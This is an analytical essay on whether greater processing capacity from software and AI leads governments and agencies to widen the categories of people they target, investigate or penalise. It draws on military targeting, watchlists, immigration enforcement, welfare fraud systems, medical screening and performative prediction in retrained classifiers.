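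The software probably affected who counted as a target more than it affected the total destruction. An army can flatten a district without knowing who lives there, but it cannot easily pick out tens of thousands of junior fighters and wait for each to come home without automating most of the work. Commanders seem to have chosen to include junior fighters, and Lavender let officers apply that wider category. The best evidence that capacity then widened the category further is testimony from very few people that officers lowered the threshold on quiet days to keep the attacks going.

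### American strikes on people nobody had identified

The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan widened a similar category with much less automation. At first the agency mainly looked for al-Qaeda leaders it could name. In 2008 President George W. Bush gave it more freedom to kill unidentified people who behaved like militants, such as armed men driving in a convoy towards the Afghan border. These attacks became known as signature strikes. The number of drone strikes in Pakistan rose from a handful in 2007 to more than 100 in 2010, under Barack Obama.

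In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria for strikes were too loose. The officials joked that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought it had found a training camp. Unnamed officials also told the reporters that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Such a rule hides false positives, because a farmer killed in a strike is counted as a combatant by default.

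People watching video, rather than algorithms, judged most of these patterns. But drones gave the CIA new capacity, because they can circle above a house for far longer than crewed aircraft. Even with more surveillance, analysts could not always tell who was inside. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, although the agency had watched the site for hundreds of hours.

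Slides that the Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a National Security Agency program that experimented with automated scoring to search the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. At a threshold that missed half of the known couriers, one version wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people, which would be about 99,000 people across all 55 million. The slides do not show that anyone used the scores to choose targets for strikes.

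A government can also widen who counts as an enemy just by announcing it, without new software, as the US has done. In September 2025, US forces began killing people on boats they suspected of smuggling drugs. The Coast Guard would normally have stopped such boats and arrested the crew. The government called the dead "narco-terrorists" and said it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

### A thousand targets in a day in Iran

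When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff process targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In 2024, Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported that an American army unit of about 20 people using Maven could nearly match the targeting staff of some 2,000 that worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

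This large increase in capacity does not necessarily mean that the military attacked new kinds of target. Armed forces bombed missile launchers, air defences and headquarters long before Maven existed. If planners in 2015 would have listed the same sites and struck them over several weeks, the software changed only the pace.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In press reports described by Newsweek, American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

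If planners chose the school because an old record described it as a military site, they made a terrible error in applying an existing category. The category would have widened if commanders had begun to accept older or unchecked records to keep up the pace. Investigators could test this by comparing how recently staff had checked each target in this campaign and in earlier ones.

### Two million people on a watchlist

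The US government's main terrorism watchlist contains people the government knows or suspects to be involved in terrorism. Border officers, airline security and police all use it. The list had about 680,000 people in 2013, according to documents published by the Intercept, and about 1.2 million in 2017. CBS News reported in 2023 that it had reached about two million. Most are foreigners, and many have probably never tried to enter the United States.

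The usual standard for adding someone to the list is reasonable suspicion that they are, have been or intend to be engaged in terrorism. Officials need specific information, but the leaked 2013 guidance did not require "concrete facts". It also allowed exceptions to the standard, such as for some visa applicants related to suspected terrorists. Of the 680,000 people on the list that year, about 280,000 had no recognised link to a terrorist group.

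The size of the list is weak evidence of a lower threshold, because the government might have learned about more suspects or kept old names for longer. A 2010 rule change is better evidence, because it meant a single credible tip could be enough to put someone on the watchlist. On Christmas Day 2009, a man had tried to blow up a flight to Detroit. His father had warned an American embassy about him, but officials had not put him on the list. The missed case and the public anger that followed led officials to accept thinner evidence, without any new software.

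Computers make a long watchlist practical because a database can compare each passenger with two million names with almost no effort, which a border guard with a printed list could never do. Review does little to limit the list's length. The Associated Press reported that agencies nominated 468,749 people in 2013 and that the government rejected only about 1 percent of the nominations.

The terrorism watchlist has also gained new uses and new kinds of people. The government acknowledged in 2019 that it had given more than 1,400 private bodies access, including some police forces at universities and hospitals. In February 2025 it changed the definition of who counts as a terrorist by designating eight cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations, which meant their suspected members could be added to the list.

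### New rules and new tools for visa holders and migrants

American immigration policy changed so quickly in 2025 that people can easily mistake changes officials made in writing for effects of software. The table separates some of these written changes from what the software did.

| Change | New legal ground or new tool? | Does it widen the category? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban on most citizens of 12 countries, June 2025 | New ground | Yes, by nationality |
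| Guidance to count "anti-American" views against applicants, August 2025 | New ground | Yes, by opinion |
| AI review of student visa holders' social media, reported March 2025 | New tool, with an old power that officials had rarely used | Yes, if a post is enough to lose a visa |
| Continuous checks on 55 million visa holders, announced August 2025 | Mainly a new tool | Not if the grounds and standard of proof stay the same |
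| Bulk search of students' names in a police database, spring 2025 | New tool | Yes, because a match replaced a finding |

Axios, citing unnamed officials, reported that the State Department would use AI reviews to look for students who appeared to support Hamas. A law from long before AI lets the secretary of state seek to deport someone whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The government used this law against Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident. He had been a prominent spokesman for protesters at Columbia University, so officials had little need for software to find him.

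At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official said his team had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people and written reports on between 100 and 200 of them. Many of the names came from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel. Using names that an outside group had already collected saved the government much of the work of finding people to investigate. In September the judge ruled that the policy of targeting people for their political speech violated the First Amendment.

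The bulk search of students' names is a clearer case of easy matching widening a category. Immigration officials ran 1.3 million foreign students through a national police database and got about 6,400 matches. They then ended the official records of several thousand students, which put their right to stay in doubt. Under the regulations, a student can lose legal status for dropping out or being convicted of a serious violent crime, for example. The database also includes people who were arrested but never convicted.

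One of those students, Akshar Patel, had faced a reckless driving charge that was later dropped. His name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students. An official replied within a day with an instruction to end all of their records, which left little time to look at each case. As in Robodebt, officials acted on matches that they should have investigated first.

After students won dozens of emergency court orders, the government restored the records in April. Within days it issued a policy letting officials end a student's record once the State Department had revoked the visa. The policy covered part of the wider category that officials had already used.

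The checks on all 55 million US visa holders could mostly be a way to apply existing rules to more people. The government could already revoke a visa if someone overstayed or committed a crime, and it can now find more of these people after they arrive. In January 2026 the State Department said it had revoked more than 100,000 visas in a year. To show how much of the increase came from a lower standard, it would need to publish the reasons and how many people had a conviction, rather than an arrest or an online post.

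Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports migrants, has also bought better tools for finding people. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps staff choose and track people for deportation. Using it to find someone whom a judge has already ordered to leave extends the agency's reach. In July the agency obtained access to records of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, though courts later restricted this access. This was a new use of the records, because officers could now use the address a patient gave to get medical care to find her.

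Officials can also change what software recommends without replacing it. Since 2013 the same agency had used a risk assessment program to help decide whether to detain migrants or release them while their cases continued. In 2017 it removed the program's option to recommend release, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation. The program still assessed each person's risk of fleeing or harming someone. Civil liberties lawyers found that the New York office had released about 47 percent of low-risk people before June 2017, and about 3 percent in the two years after.

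## Is capacity the cause, or do political choices decide?

Many of the institutions described so far gained capacity while their leaders were asking for tougher enforcement, so it is hard to tell which widened the category. A housing office might start to pursue tenants with long-staying guests because new software makes this easy, or because the mayor has promised voters a crackdown. If easier processing is the cause, a city should be wary of buying such software even when its managers are lenient, whereas if politics is the cause, the council's votes matter more than its purchases.

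### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What happens first | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity comes first | The office becomes able to handle more cases | Staff look for ways to use the new capacity, and similar offices without it keep the old category |
| Political demand comes first | Leaders call for a wider category | A speech, law or order, followed by a purchase to carry it out |
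| The two develop together | Either | Small steps in turn, such as a pilot, a savings target based on it, and a bigger system to meet the target |
| Nothing widened | A faulty system starts work | Decisions that break the office's own rules, which it corrects once it learns of them |

The reported order to strike junior fighters in Gaza came before the general use of Lavender's lists, which fits the second explanation. Robodebt fits the third better, since officials had a backlog they could not process and the government wanted savings. The department kept sending demands after the flaws were public, which made the scheme look less like a simple error and more like a rule the department had in effect adopted.

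Capacity may matter even when the political demand came first. A council might want for twenty years to stop tenants from taking in lodgers, but do nothing because it cannot enforce a ban. If it passes the ban a month after buying software that makes enforcement possible, it might never have acted without the software.

### Six American welfare systems

Dedyaev asks a related question about six systems run by US states and counties: when does a system that supports people become one that controls them, and can it change back?

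| System | What it does | What Dedyaev found |
|---|---|---|
| New York, unemployment insurance | Flags possible fraud | A tool from the 2020 emergency became permanent, and appeals became harder |
| Michigan, unemployment insurance (MiDAS) | Flagged fraud and decided cases | It became punitive until courts and legislators forced a partial reversal |
| Illinois, Medicaid | Assigns patients to health plans | It spread to about 80 percent of the state's recipients, with firmer backing in law |
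| Allegheny County, child welfare | Scores reports about children | It did not change in nine years of outside criticism |
| Washington State, foster care | Helps direct support to young people leaving care | The legislature twice reinforced its supportive purpose |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness | Finds people likely to lose their homes | It did not move towards control |

Dedyaev examined each system at two or three moments, such as its launch and the period after a court ruling, which gave him fourteen time points. At each one he coded the answers to six questions. Does the system do what the agency says it does? How well do appeals work? Does the law tie people's entitlements to the system? Where does a human make the decision? Which results does the agency advertise? Who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone? This produced 84 codes, based on 52 documents.

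He considers the last question decisive, and codes the cost as falling on the state, the recipient or both. When the Los Angeles system makes a mistake, the county spends money on someone who may not have needed it, whereas a mistake by MiDAS meant that the claimant had to repay her benefit plus a large penalty. His coding is close to s in the break-even formula, which is the share of the harm that an office bears itself.

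Dedyaev calls the shift from support to control an institutional ratchet. An agency can count the money it has recovered more easily than the evictions that never happened, and it can cite the recovered sum in its next budget request. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked. Software and law then fix the stricter practice in place, because no caseworker can soften it for one person. According to Dedyaev, a system moves back only under outside pressure, such as a court ruling, a new law or a public scandal. Michigan's automated fraud findings began with a single administrative decision, and reversing them took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

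He also identifies conditions that stopped the ratchet. The Los Angeles system cannot punish anyone, staff make the decisions, no law links the model to people's entitlements, and outside researchers evaluate the programme. In Washington, the law sets a supportive goal. Outside pressure mattered less than he might have expected. Allegheny's system faced the most criticism of the six and stayed as it was, while the Illinois system changed with hardly any criticism.

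### How much can six cases show?

Dedyaev coded everything himself. He published his codebook so others could repeat the work, but nobody has yet shown that a second coder would reach the same answers. Some codes, such as whether an appeal procedure works well in practice, require a lot of judgement.

He also chose each system to show a particular part of the mechanism. He included Michigan because it changed and was forced back, and Los Angeles because it did not change. Because the six systems were chosen this way, we cannot use them to estimate how common the ratchet is. Three moved towards control without being forced to, and none moved the other way. If the direction were a coin toss, all three would move towards control one time in eight.

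Dedyaev's central finding is that who bears the consequences of errors decides whether a system supports or controls people. This is partly circular, because Dedyaev also uses who bears those consequences to measure whether a system supports or controls people. It would be more informative to record at the start who bears the consequences, and then test whether that predicts something measured separately, such as the number of penalties five years later.

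The Michigan comparison makes switching the system off look harder than it was. The agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases on its own in 2015, about two years after the launch and after claimants had sued. Most of the nine years was spent establishing who was owed compensation. Repairing harm is slow and expensive in almost any dispute, so the nine years are weaker evidence that agencies cannot change course.

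Dedyaev considers other explanations for the drift and finds no pattern by political party or by who built the software. To test whether emergencies explain it, he compares New York with Michigan and says that both systems came out of the pandemic. The comparison fails because Michigan's system, MiDAS, dates from 2013, as his own table of cases shows.

The study's biggest gap on capacity is that all six agencies had an algorithm, and none of the six codes records how many cases an agency could handle. An agency with paper files might have become just as strict under the same budget pressure. The study also measures how harsh a system is, which can change without any new kind of case. New York is the exception, since Dedyaev reports that it found fraud without having to prove intent and extended its tool to a second programme. Overall, his work gives good reasons to look at who bears the consequences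 of mistakes, but much less reason to believe in a general law of drift.

### A homelessness programme with too few places

Dedyaev relies on the Los Angeles system to show where the ratchet stops. The county's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model that searches county records for people who still have a home but are at high risk of losing it. Staff contact them and offer a case manager and financial help, which averages $6,469 over four to six months.

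Dedyaev writes that early assessments show a substantial fall in homelessness, but *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. Staff tried to reach 1,620 people during the pilot, and 335 enrolled. Within 18 months, 1.8 percent of those who enrolled had used a shelter or street outreach, 71 percent lower than the 6.2 percent among similar people who had not enrolled. But the county did not assign people to the programme at random, and those who answered the phone and accepted help may already have been in a steadier position. On the main measure, any record of homelessness, the figures were 26.6 and 30.9 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. A randomised trial should give a more reliable answer in 2027.

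The trial is possible because staff pick people at random. They do so because demand exceeds the unit's capacity, according to slides from the California Policy Lab (2024), which built the model. The unit serves about 700 people a year, and an LA County spending announcement includes support for 750 households. A draft plan from LA County (2025) includes 300 slots in both 2025–26 and 2026–27. If each household uses a slot for four to six months, those slots can serve 600 to 900 households a year, so capacity seems to have stayed roughly level.

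This makes Los Angeles a poor test of what extra capacity does. A programme that turns away people who clearly qualify has no reason to look for new kinds of people to help. If the county paid for ten times as many places, staff might work further down the list or accept different sorts of need. That would also widen the category of people the programme acts on, but those added would get rent money and a case manager.

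### Allegheny County's child-welfare scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software since August 2016 to help decide which calls about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation whenever someone alleges abuse as the law defines it. For the remaining calls, which mostly concern neglect, a staff member called a screener decides whether to investigate. The tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child of 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

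In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied almost 80,000 calls from before and after the tool arrived. They found no large increase in investigations for white or Black children, although a default like this could easily have led to one. After they adjusted for the kind of allegation and other differences, the share of calls investigated rose by about one percentage point for white children, which is too small to distinguish from no change, and fell by just under two points for Black children. Investigations became more common among families with the highest scores.

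The mistakes also became less frequent. After the tool was introduced, the share of calls about Black children that led to an investigation confirming none of the allegations fell from 24.8 to 20.2 percent. For white children it fell from 21.7 to 17.8 percent. Screeners also dismissed fewer calls about children whom a court removed within the next six months. The gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated had been 10.9 percentage points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so independent research is important here.

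Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports the main findings of such an evaluation, which a Stanford team carried out for the county. The chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points overall, falling for lower-risk children and rising substantially for higher-risk ones. The county's earlier *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the tool halted a decline in the share of children investigated. If that decline would otherwise have continued, the tool caused more investigations than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

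A stable total can also hide changes for particular families. Suppose a neighbour reports that a child often goes to school without a coat. If the mother has a long history with county agencies, the family may get a high score, and a call that a screener might once have dismissed now leads to an investigation by default. If the family has no such history, the same call is more likely to go no further. The category has widened for the first family and narrowed for the second. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), from HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, objects that some of the tool's predictors put families under "permanent suspicion" because the families can do nothing to remove those predictors.

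Screeners restrained the software to some extent. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that if the software had selected a similar number of calls on its own, it would have sent two thirds of Black children to investigation, compared with about half of other children. Rittenhouse and colleagues also describe a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores, which screeners were less likely to follow than correct ones.

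Allegheny is good evidence that an agency can adopt a predictive tool without investigating many more people. It is weaker evidence about capacity, because the tool sorted the calls but each investigation still needed someone to visit the home and talk to teachers and relatives.

### Amsterdam's attempt to investigate fewer people

Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant at home. By 2019, when it began designing a model called Smart Check, caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would improve this selection, and the model's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists fewer unnecessary investigations as one of its aims.

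Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the care the city took with its welfare AI model. The city tested the model for bias, used a method whose predictions people could inspect, and consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city still tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

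The number of investigations went up, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. The journalists think the threshold for flagging an application was too low because Amsterdam had trained the model on past investigations, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy". In the real population, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

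A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The model flagged applications with scores above 0.56. If half of the training cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 56 to 44 that a case deserved it. If only 7 percent of real applicants deserve it, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of roughly 9 percent. This assumes that the model was accurate on its training cases and that only the mix of cases differed. If so, an official who thought that the people she investigated had probably made a serious error would have been investigating some who probably had not.

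Nobody in Amsterdam had asked for a wider category or had spare investigators to keep busy. The most likely explanation is a calibration error, which fits the fourth row of the table of explanations. The unchanged hit rate makes this less certain, because greater reach could also produce extra investigations at the same hit rate. Either way, the city was investigating more people although it had promised to investigate fewer.

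In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was ending the pilot, in which new biases had also appeared. No court or new law forced him to. This counts against a strong version of the ratchet, although a pilot is easier to abandon than a system that a whole department depends on. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that political pressure was growing, and the childcare benefits affair had brought down the national government less than three years earlier.

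The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It went back to using caseworkers, who had their own biases against women and Dutch nationals. A model with a higher threshold might have done better than the caseworkers, but the city no longer wanted to test one.

### Clearing old criminal records

Automation can also make it practical to give benefits to people who would never have applied for them. In many US states, people with an old conviction can ask a court to seal or remove it, so that most employers and landlords no longer see it. The legal scholars J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in 2020 that only 6.5 percent of eligible people in Michigan did so within five years of qualifying. Many did not know they could, and the process involved forms, fees, fingerprints and a hearing.

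In 2018, Pennsylvania passed the first law to automate the sealing of criminal records, and about a dozen states have followed. Software searches court records for people who qualify, and the state seals their records without an application. Michigan, which had earlier used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, started its system in April 2023 and cleared convictions for more than a million people at once.

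Most of this came from reaching more people, since many of them could already have applied. But automation also changed the test. A judge in Michigan had to consider whether an applicant's behaviour since the conviction justified clearing it. Software cannot judge that, so the automatic system mainly checks the type of offence and how many years have passed without a new conviction. It uses those years as a substitute for evidence of good character, which in this case helps people who would have had trouble persuading a judge.

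Pennsylvania widened the category after it began automatic sealing in 2019. In 2020 it stopped excluding people just because they had unpaid court fines, and in 2023 it added some drug felonies. This order fits the idea that capacity encourages widening. It also fits a simpler account, in which campaigners always wanted a broader law and used the early results to win over doubtful legislators. Both are probably true, because without automation a broader law would have helped few people, and campaigners would have had less reason to fight for one.

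### When doctors can suddenly look much harder

All these cases leave some doubt about whether capacity is the cause, because agencies choose when to buy software. Cases where capacity grew for some other reason provide better evidence. South Korea's thyroid cancer figures are an example from medicine.

In 1999 the South Korean government began a national screening programme for several common cancers. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many hospitals offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra, typically for $30 to $50. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993. More than 40,000 people received a diagnosis in 2011, while deaths from the disease stayed at 300 to 400 a year.

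If thyroid cancer had become 15 times as common, deaths should eventually have risen too. Better treatment could have hidden some of the increase, but to hide all of it, treatment would have had to improve at almost exactly the same pace. Regions where more people had the scan also had more diagnoses. In a separate 2016 study, Korean researchers found that tumours smaller than two centimetres accounted for 94 percent of the increase between 1999 and 2008. Doctors have long known from autopsies that many adults have tiny thyroid cancers that will never harm them.

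All of this could happen without a change in the pathologists' definition. A doctor in 1993 might well have removed a six-millimetre tumour, but she would rarely have found one. Most of the increase was therefore greater reach, in the sense used for the housing office. The increase still changed what the diagnosis meant for patients. The category had mostly contained people with a lump in the neck, and now it mostly contained people who had felt well before the scan. Nearly all of them had surgery, and most then needed hormone tablets for life.

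An agency can have the same problem without changing its rules. If software shows the housing office every night a guest spends in a flat, the office may find thousands of tenants who technically break a rule aimed at professional landlords. The rule seemed reasonable only because the office never noticed the small cases.

The Korean increase did not continue. In 2014 a group of doctors publicly warned against the scans, newspapers and television covered the warning, and thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year. After years of finding too many harmless cases, experts also narrowed the category. In 2016 an international panel of pathologists renamed one type of thyroid tumour so that it no longer counted as cancer. They could do this partly because death figures showed that the extra diagnoses were saving few lives. A fraud department has no equivalent figure unless someone investigates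 a random sample of its decisions.

### Do new prison beds create prisoners?

Erikson suggested that officials find enough offenders to fill the available cells. Prison totals alone could not show whether this happens, because a state may build more cells when it expects more prisoners. Researchers have therefore looked for prison building that did not depend on those expectations.

In lawsuits over crowding from the 1970s onwards, American judges ordered many states to relieve overcrowded prisons, and a state could comply by releasing people or by building more cells. *If You Build It, They Will Fill It* (2015), by Joshua Guetzkow and Eric Schoon, finds that these lawsuits increased both spending on prison capacity and incarceration rates between 1971 and 1996, without reducing crowding. This fits Erikson's idea. However, the study found no effect on how many people entered or left prison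 each year, so it is unclear how incarceration rates rose. Steven Levitt used similar lawsuits in a 1996 study of crime and found that prison populations grew more slowly after courts intervened. The two results may differ because a court order limits numbers immediately, while new prisons take years to build.

In *Do Private Prisons Affect Criminal Sentencing?* (2023), Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker compared courts on either side of state borders when a prison opened in one of the states. Judges gave slightly longer sentences after a private prison opened, but only for about two months, and public prison openings had no such effect. The researchers thought the new prison was briefly on judges' minds. If judges had been lengthening sentences to fill beds, the effect should have lasted and appeared with public prisons too.

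These studies support a modest version of the capacity explanation. More beds can let a prison population grow, but judges do not seem to change their sentencing standards because a new prison has empty beds. Judges have sentencing rules to follow, and they have no budget that depends on the number of prisoners. Korean hospitals, by contrast, charged for each scan, and no rule required them to stop.

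### What carries over to AI?

AI is more like the ultrasound scanner than the prison. A prison needs a bed for every extra prisoner, but an agency that uses a language model to read files and draft letters can examine far more people without hiring anyone. Little then limits how many people it can act on if the action is only a letter, though the number of staff still limits home visits, as in Allegheny.

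The comparison is limited because none of the evaluations above tested a language model, and most of the systems were scoring tools built for one purpose. A general-purpose model can take on a new task as soon as an official describes it. New uses could therefore be easier to start than in Dedyaev's cases, where an agency had to commission a system. They might also be easier to stop, because the agency has invested less in each one.

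AI also makes the causes easier to separate in one way. When the price of a commercial model halves, the cause is usually competition between companies, not a city's housing policy. Agencies with digital records can use the cheaper model immediately, while those with paper files have to wait. If both groups face the same political pressure and the first widens its categories sooner, capacity is a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because an agency that digitised its files early may also be more ambitious in other ways.

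### A study that would separate the explanations

A public agency could avoid that problem by using a lottery. Suppose a national benefits agency has 60 local offices, all under the same law and minister. It picks 30 at random to receive AI software that doubles the number of cases they can handle, and gives the software to the rest two years later. Managers in every office keep their usual freedom to decide what evidence is enough, because the study is about how they use that freedom.

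Caseloads would rise in the first 30 offices whether or not the category widened, so the researchers need a separate measure of the category. Every three months they could slip 200 old, doubtful files into each office's normal work, with the names changed and the true answers already known. If an office used to act on 30 percent of such files and now acts on 40 percent, its category has widened. The researchers would intercept the letters so that no real claimant suffered. They would also record every change to a threshold and every new use of the data, and reinvestigate a random sample of real decisions.

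Sixty offices should be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If the share of test files acted on typically varies by about ten percentage points between offices, the study would have a good chance of detecting an average difference of seven points. Measuring each office before the lottery would improve that chance.

The agency could also require half of the offices in each group to automatically compensate wrongly accused people from their own budgets. If Dedyaev is right about error costs, the software should widen the category less in those offices. The study would need roughly four times as many offices to measure that difference as precisely as the main effect, so a small agency might have to settle for a rough estimate.

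Each explanation predicts a different result. If capacity is the cause, the offices with software will begin to act on more of the test files even if the minister says nothing new. If political demand is the cause, offices with and without software will change together after a speech or an order. If the two work together, an order will have a much larger effect in the offices with software. If the software merely makes errors, the offices using it will act on too many files at first, then return to their old standard once they hear about the mistakes.

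Evidence from one agency cannot show whether capacity also changes what ministers want. To test this, researchers could compare cities that narrowly won a grant to buy the software with cities that narrowly missed out. If the winners' councils were more likely to tighten their rules over the next five years, the software would have influenced the politics too.

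## Does an AI system's specification stay the same when the category it applies widens?

An AI system's specification is the statement of what the system is to do, including its definitions, its threshold and the actions it may take. The system can start to act on different cases even if nobody changes the specification.

Suppose a benefits agency introduces a classifier, software that flags a claim for an investigator if the chance of fraud is more than 50 percent. Its specification defines fraud as knowingly giving false information. The agency also sets aside 1,000 old claims to run through the classifier again later. In the first year, the classifier flags 60 of them.

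### Same words, same cases, same consequences

Two years later the specification has the same words, but "likely fraud" covers more claims. When the agency reruns the 1,000 old claims, the classifier flags 110, including the original 60. The other 50 come from people whose reported earnings did not match their tax records and who never answered a letter about it. An auditor who compared only the documents would miss this change.

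The consequences of being flagged have also changed, although the claim still goes to an investigator, as the specification requires. An investigator used to telephone the claimant while her payments continued. Now the agency suspends her payments until an investigator is free, so she loses about six weeks' income. This affects even the 60 people the classifier would always have flagged.

Sometimes a category's wording has to change for it to keep covering the same cases. For example, because of inflation, the British government would have to keep raising the Universal Credit savings limit to exclude the same people.

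### How staff habits become training data

Caseworkers label each file "fraud" or "not fraud" when they close it, and each year the agency retrains its fraud classifier on the newest files. If caseworkers begin to use the "fraud" label more loosely, the next version of the classifier learns the looser meaning.

In 30 percent of the claims with a mismatch and no reply, the claimant lied. Staff used to investigate every such claim, so the first version of the classifier correctly gives them a 30 percent chance of fraud and does not flag them. Then the agency starts to check far more people, and staff cannot keep up. Out of every 100 of these claims, they now investigate 40 and find fraud in 12. They record another 30 as fraud only because the claimant did not reply. They have no time to assess the last 30, so they rely on the classifier, and the share of those 30 they record as fraud equals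 its score.

| | Score staff see | Fraud found by investigating | Fraud assumed from silence | Fraud copied from the score | Total labelled fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 30% | 12 | 30 | 9 | 51 |
| Second retraining | 51% | 12 | 30 | 15.3 | 57.3 |
| After many retrainings | 60% | 12 | 30 | 18 | 60 |

After the first retraining the score is 51 percent, so the classifier begins to flag all of these claims. After the second it is 57.3 percent, and it eventually settles at 60 percent, twice the true rate.

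Most of the rise comes from treating silence as fraud. If staff had properly investigated the last 30 claims instead of copying the score, the total would have stayed at 51, so copying adds the other nine points. Copying alone would have done no harm, because the score would have stayed at the correct 30 percent.

The agency could easily miss this. Nobody wrote down "no reply" as a sign of fraud, and a network may have learned it as part of an unnamed pattern, as Törnberg and colleagues describe. Checking the classifier against the agency's own records would not help. At 60 percent, the score matches those records perfectly because it helped to produce them.

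### When does retraining settle?

Computer scientists call this performative prediction, because the predictions help shape the data later used to test them. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues defined a model as performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, like the score of 60 percent above. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data.

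*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data can change when the model changes a little. The loss, which measures the model's errors, must curve upwards at least as sharply as γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. In the fraud example, with squared errors, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.3, because one extra point on the score adds 0.3 of a point to the labels. Each retraining therefore closes 70 percent of the remaining gap to 60. The theorem gives no guarantee if any of its assumptions fails.

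*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a stable model need not be the one with the smallest error on the data it produces, and that some problems have no stable point at all. Suppose staff telephone silent claimants only when the score is above 50 percent. In those years they find the true rate of fraud, so the score falls to 30 percent. They then stop telephoning and go back to treating silence as fraud, which pushes the score above 50 percent again.

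Thresholds can also make the effects of a temporary change permanent. Suppose that some staff follow the classifier, recording fraud in every claim it flags and in no others. With the threshold at 50 percent and the score below it, staff as a whole label 42 of every 100 claims as fraud, so the score settles at 42 percent and the classifier flags none of them. If a manager lowers the threshold to 40 percent for one year, the staff who follow the classifier record another 30 claims as fraud, and the score rises to 72 percent. Restoring the 50 percent threshold does not undo this, because the score is now above it. The specification has its original wording again, but the classifier still flags people it did not flag before the change.

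Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. In his simplest case, the next model equals the feedback strength times the current model, plus a stable signal, which is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. He proves that retraining can settle even under very strong feedback if the training penalises large predictions enough. The resulting model keeps the pattern of the stable signal but not its scale, so it could still rank claims in the right order even though a 50 percent threshold no longer had the same meaning.

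A signal can be stable in this sense and still be wrong. In the fraud example, 30 of the stable signal's 42 points come from the assumption that people who do not reply are lying.

Hardt's formula could give an agency an early warning, because three successive versions are enough to estimate the feedback. Here the score rose by 21 points and then by 6.3, a ratio of 0.3, which implies that it will end at 60 percent. This works only if nothing else changes between versions, which is unlikely in a real agency. Hardt proved his results for simplified models and did not test them in an agency.

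### When the rule is written in ordinary words

An agency that uses a language model can give the model its rule as text instead of training it on labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach in content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove. The policy becomes part of the prompt, the instructions given to the model with each case. An edit to the policy therefore applies to every later decision without retraining, just as a changed threshold in software does.

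A single policy change can affect a large share of cases. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from RedNotes to study hostility between men and women. After the moderation policy changed, 10,000 of the same posts needed a different label.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that judge whether another AI system has followed a safety policy. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the models changed between 32 and 71 percent of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A model should respond this way when the meaning changes, but four small models also changed verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed had kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1 percent more verdicts than running the same text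 again.

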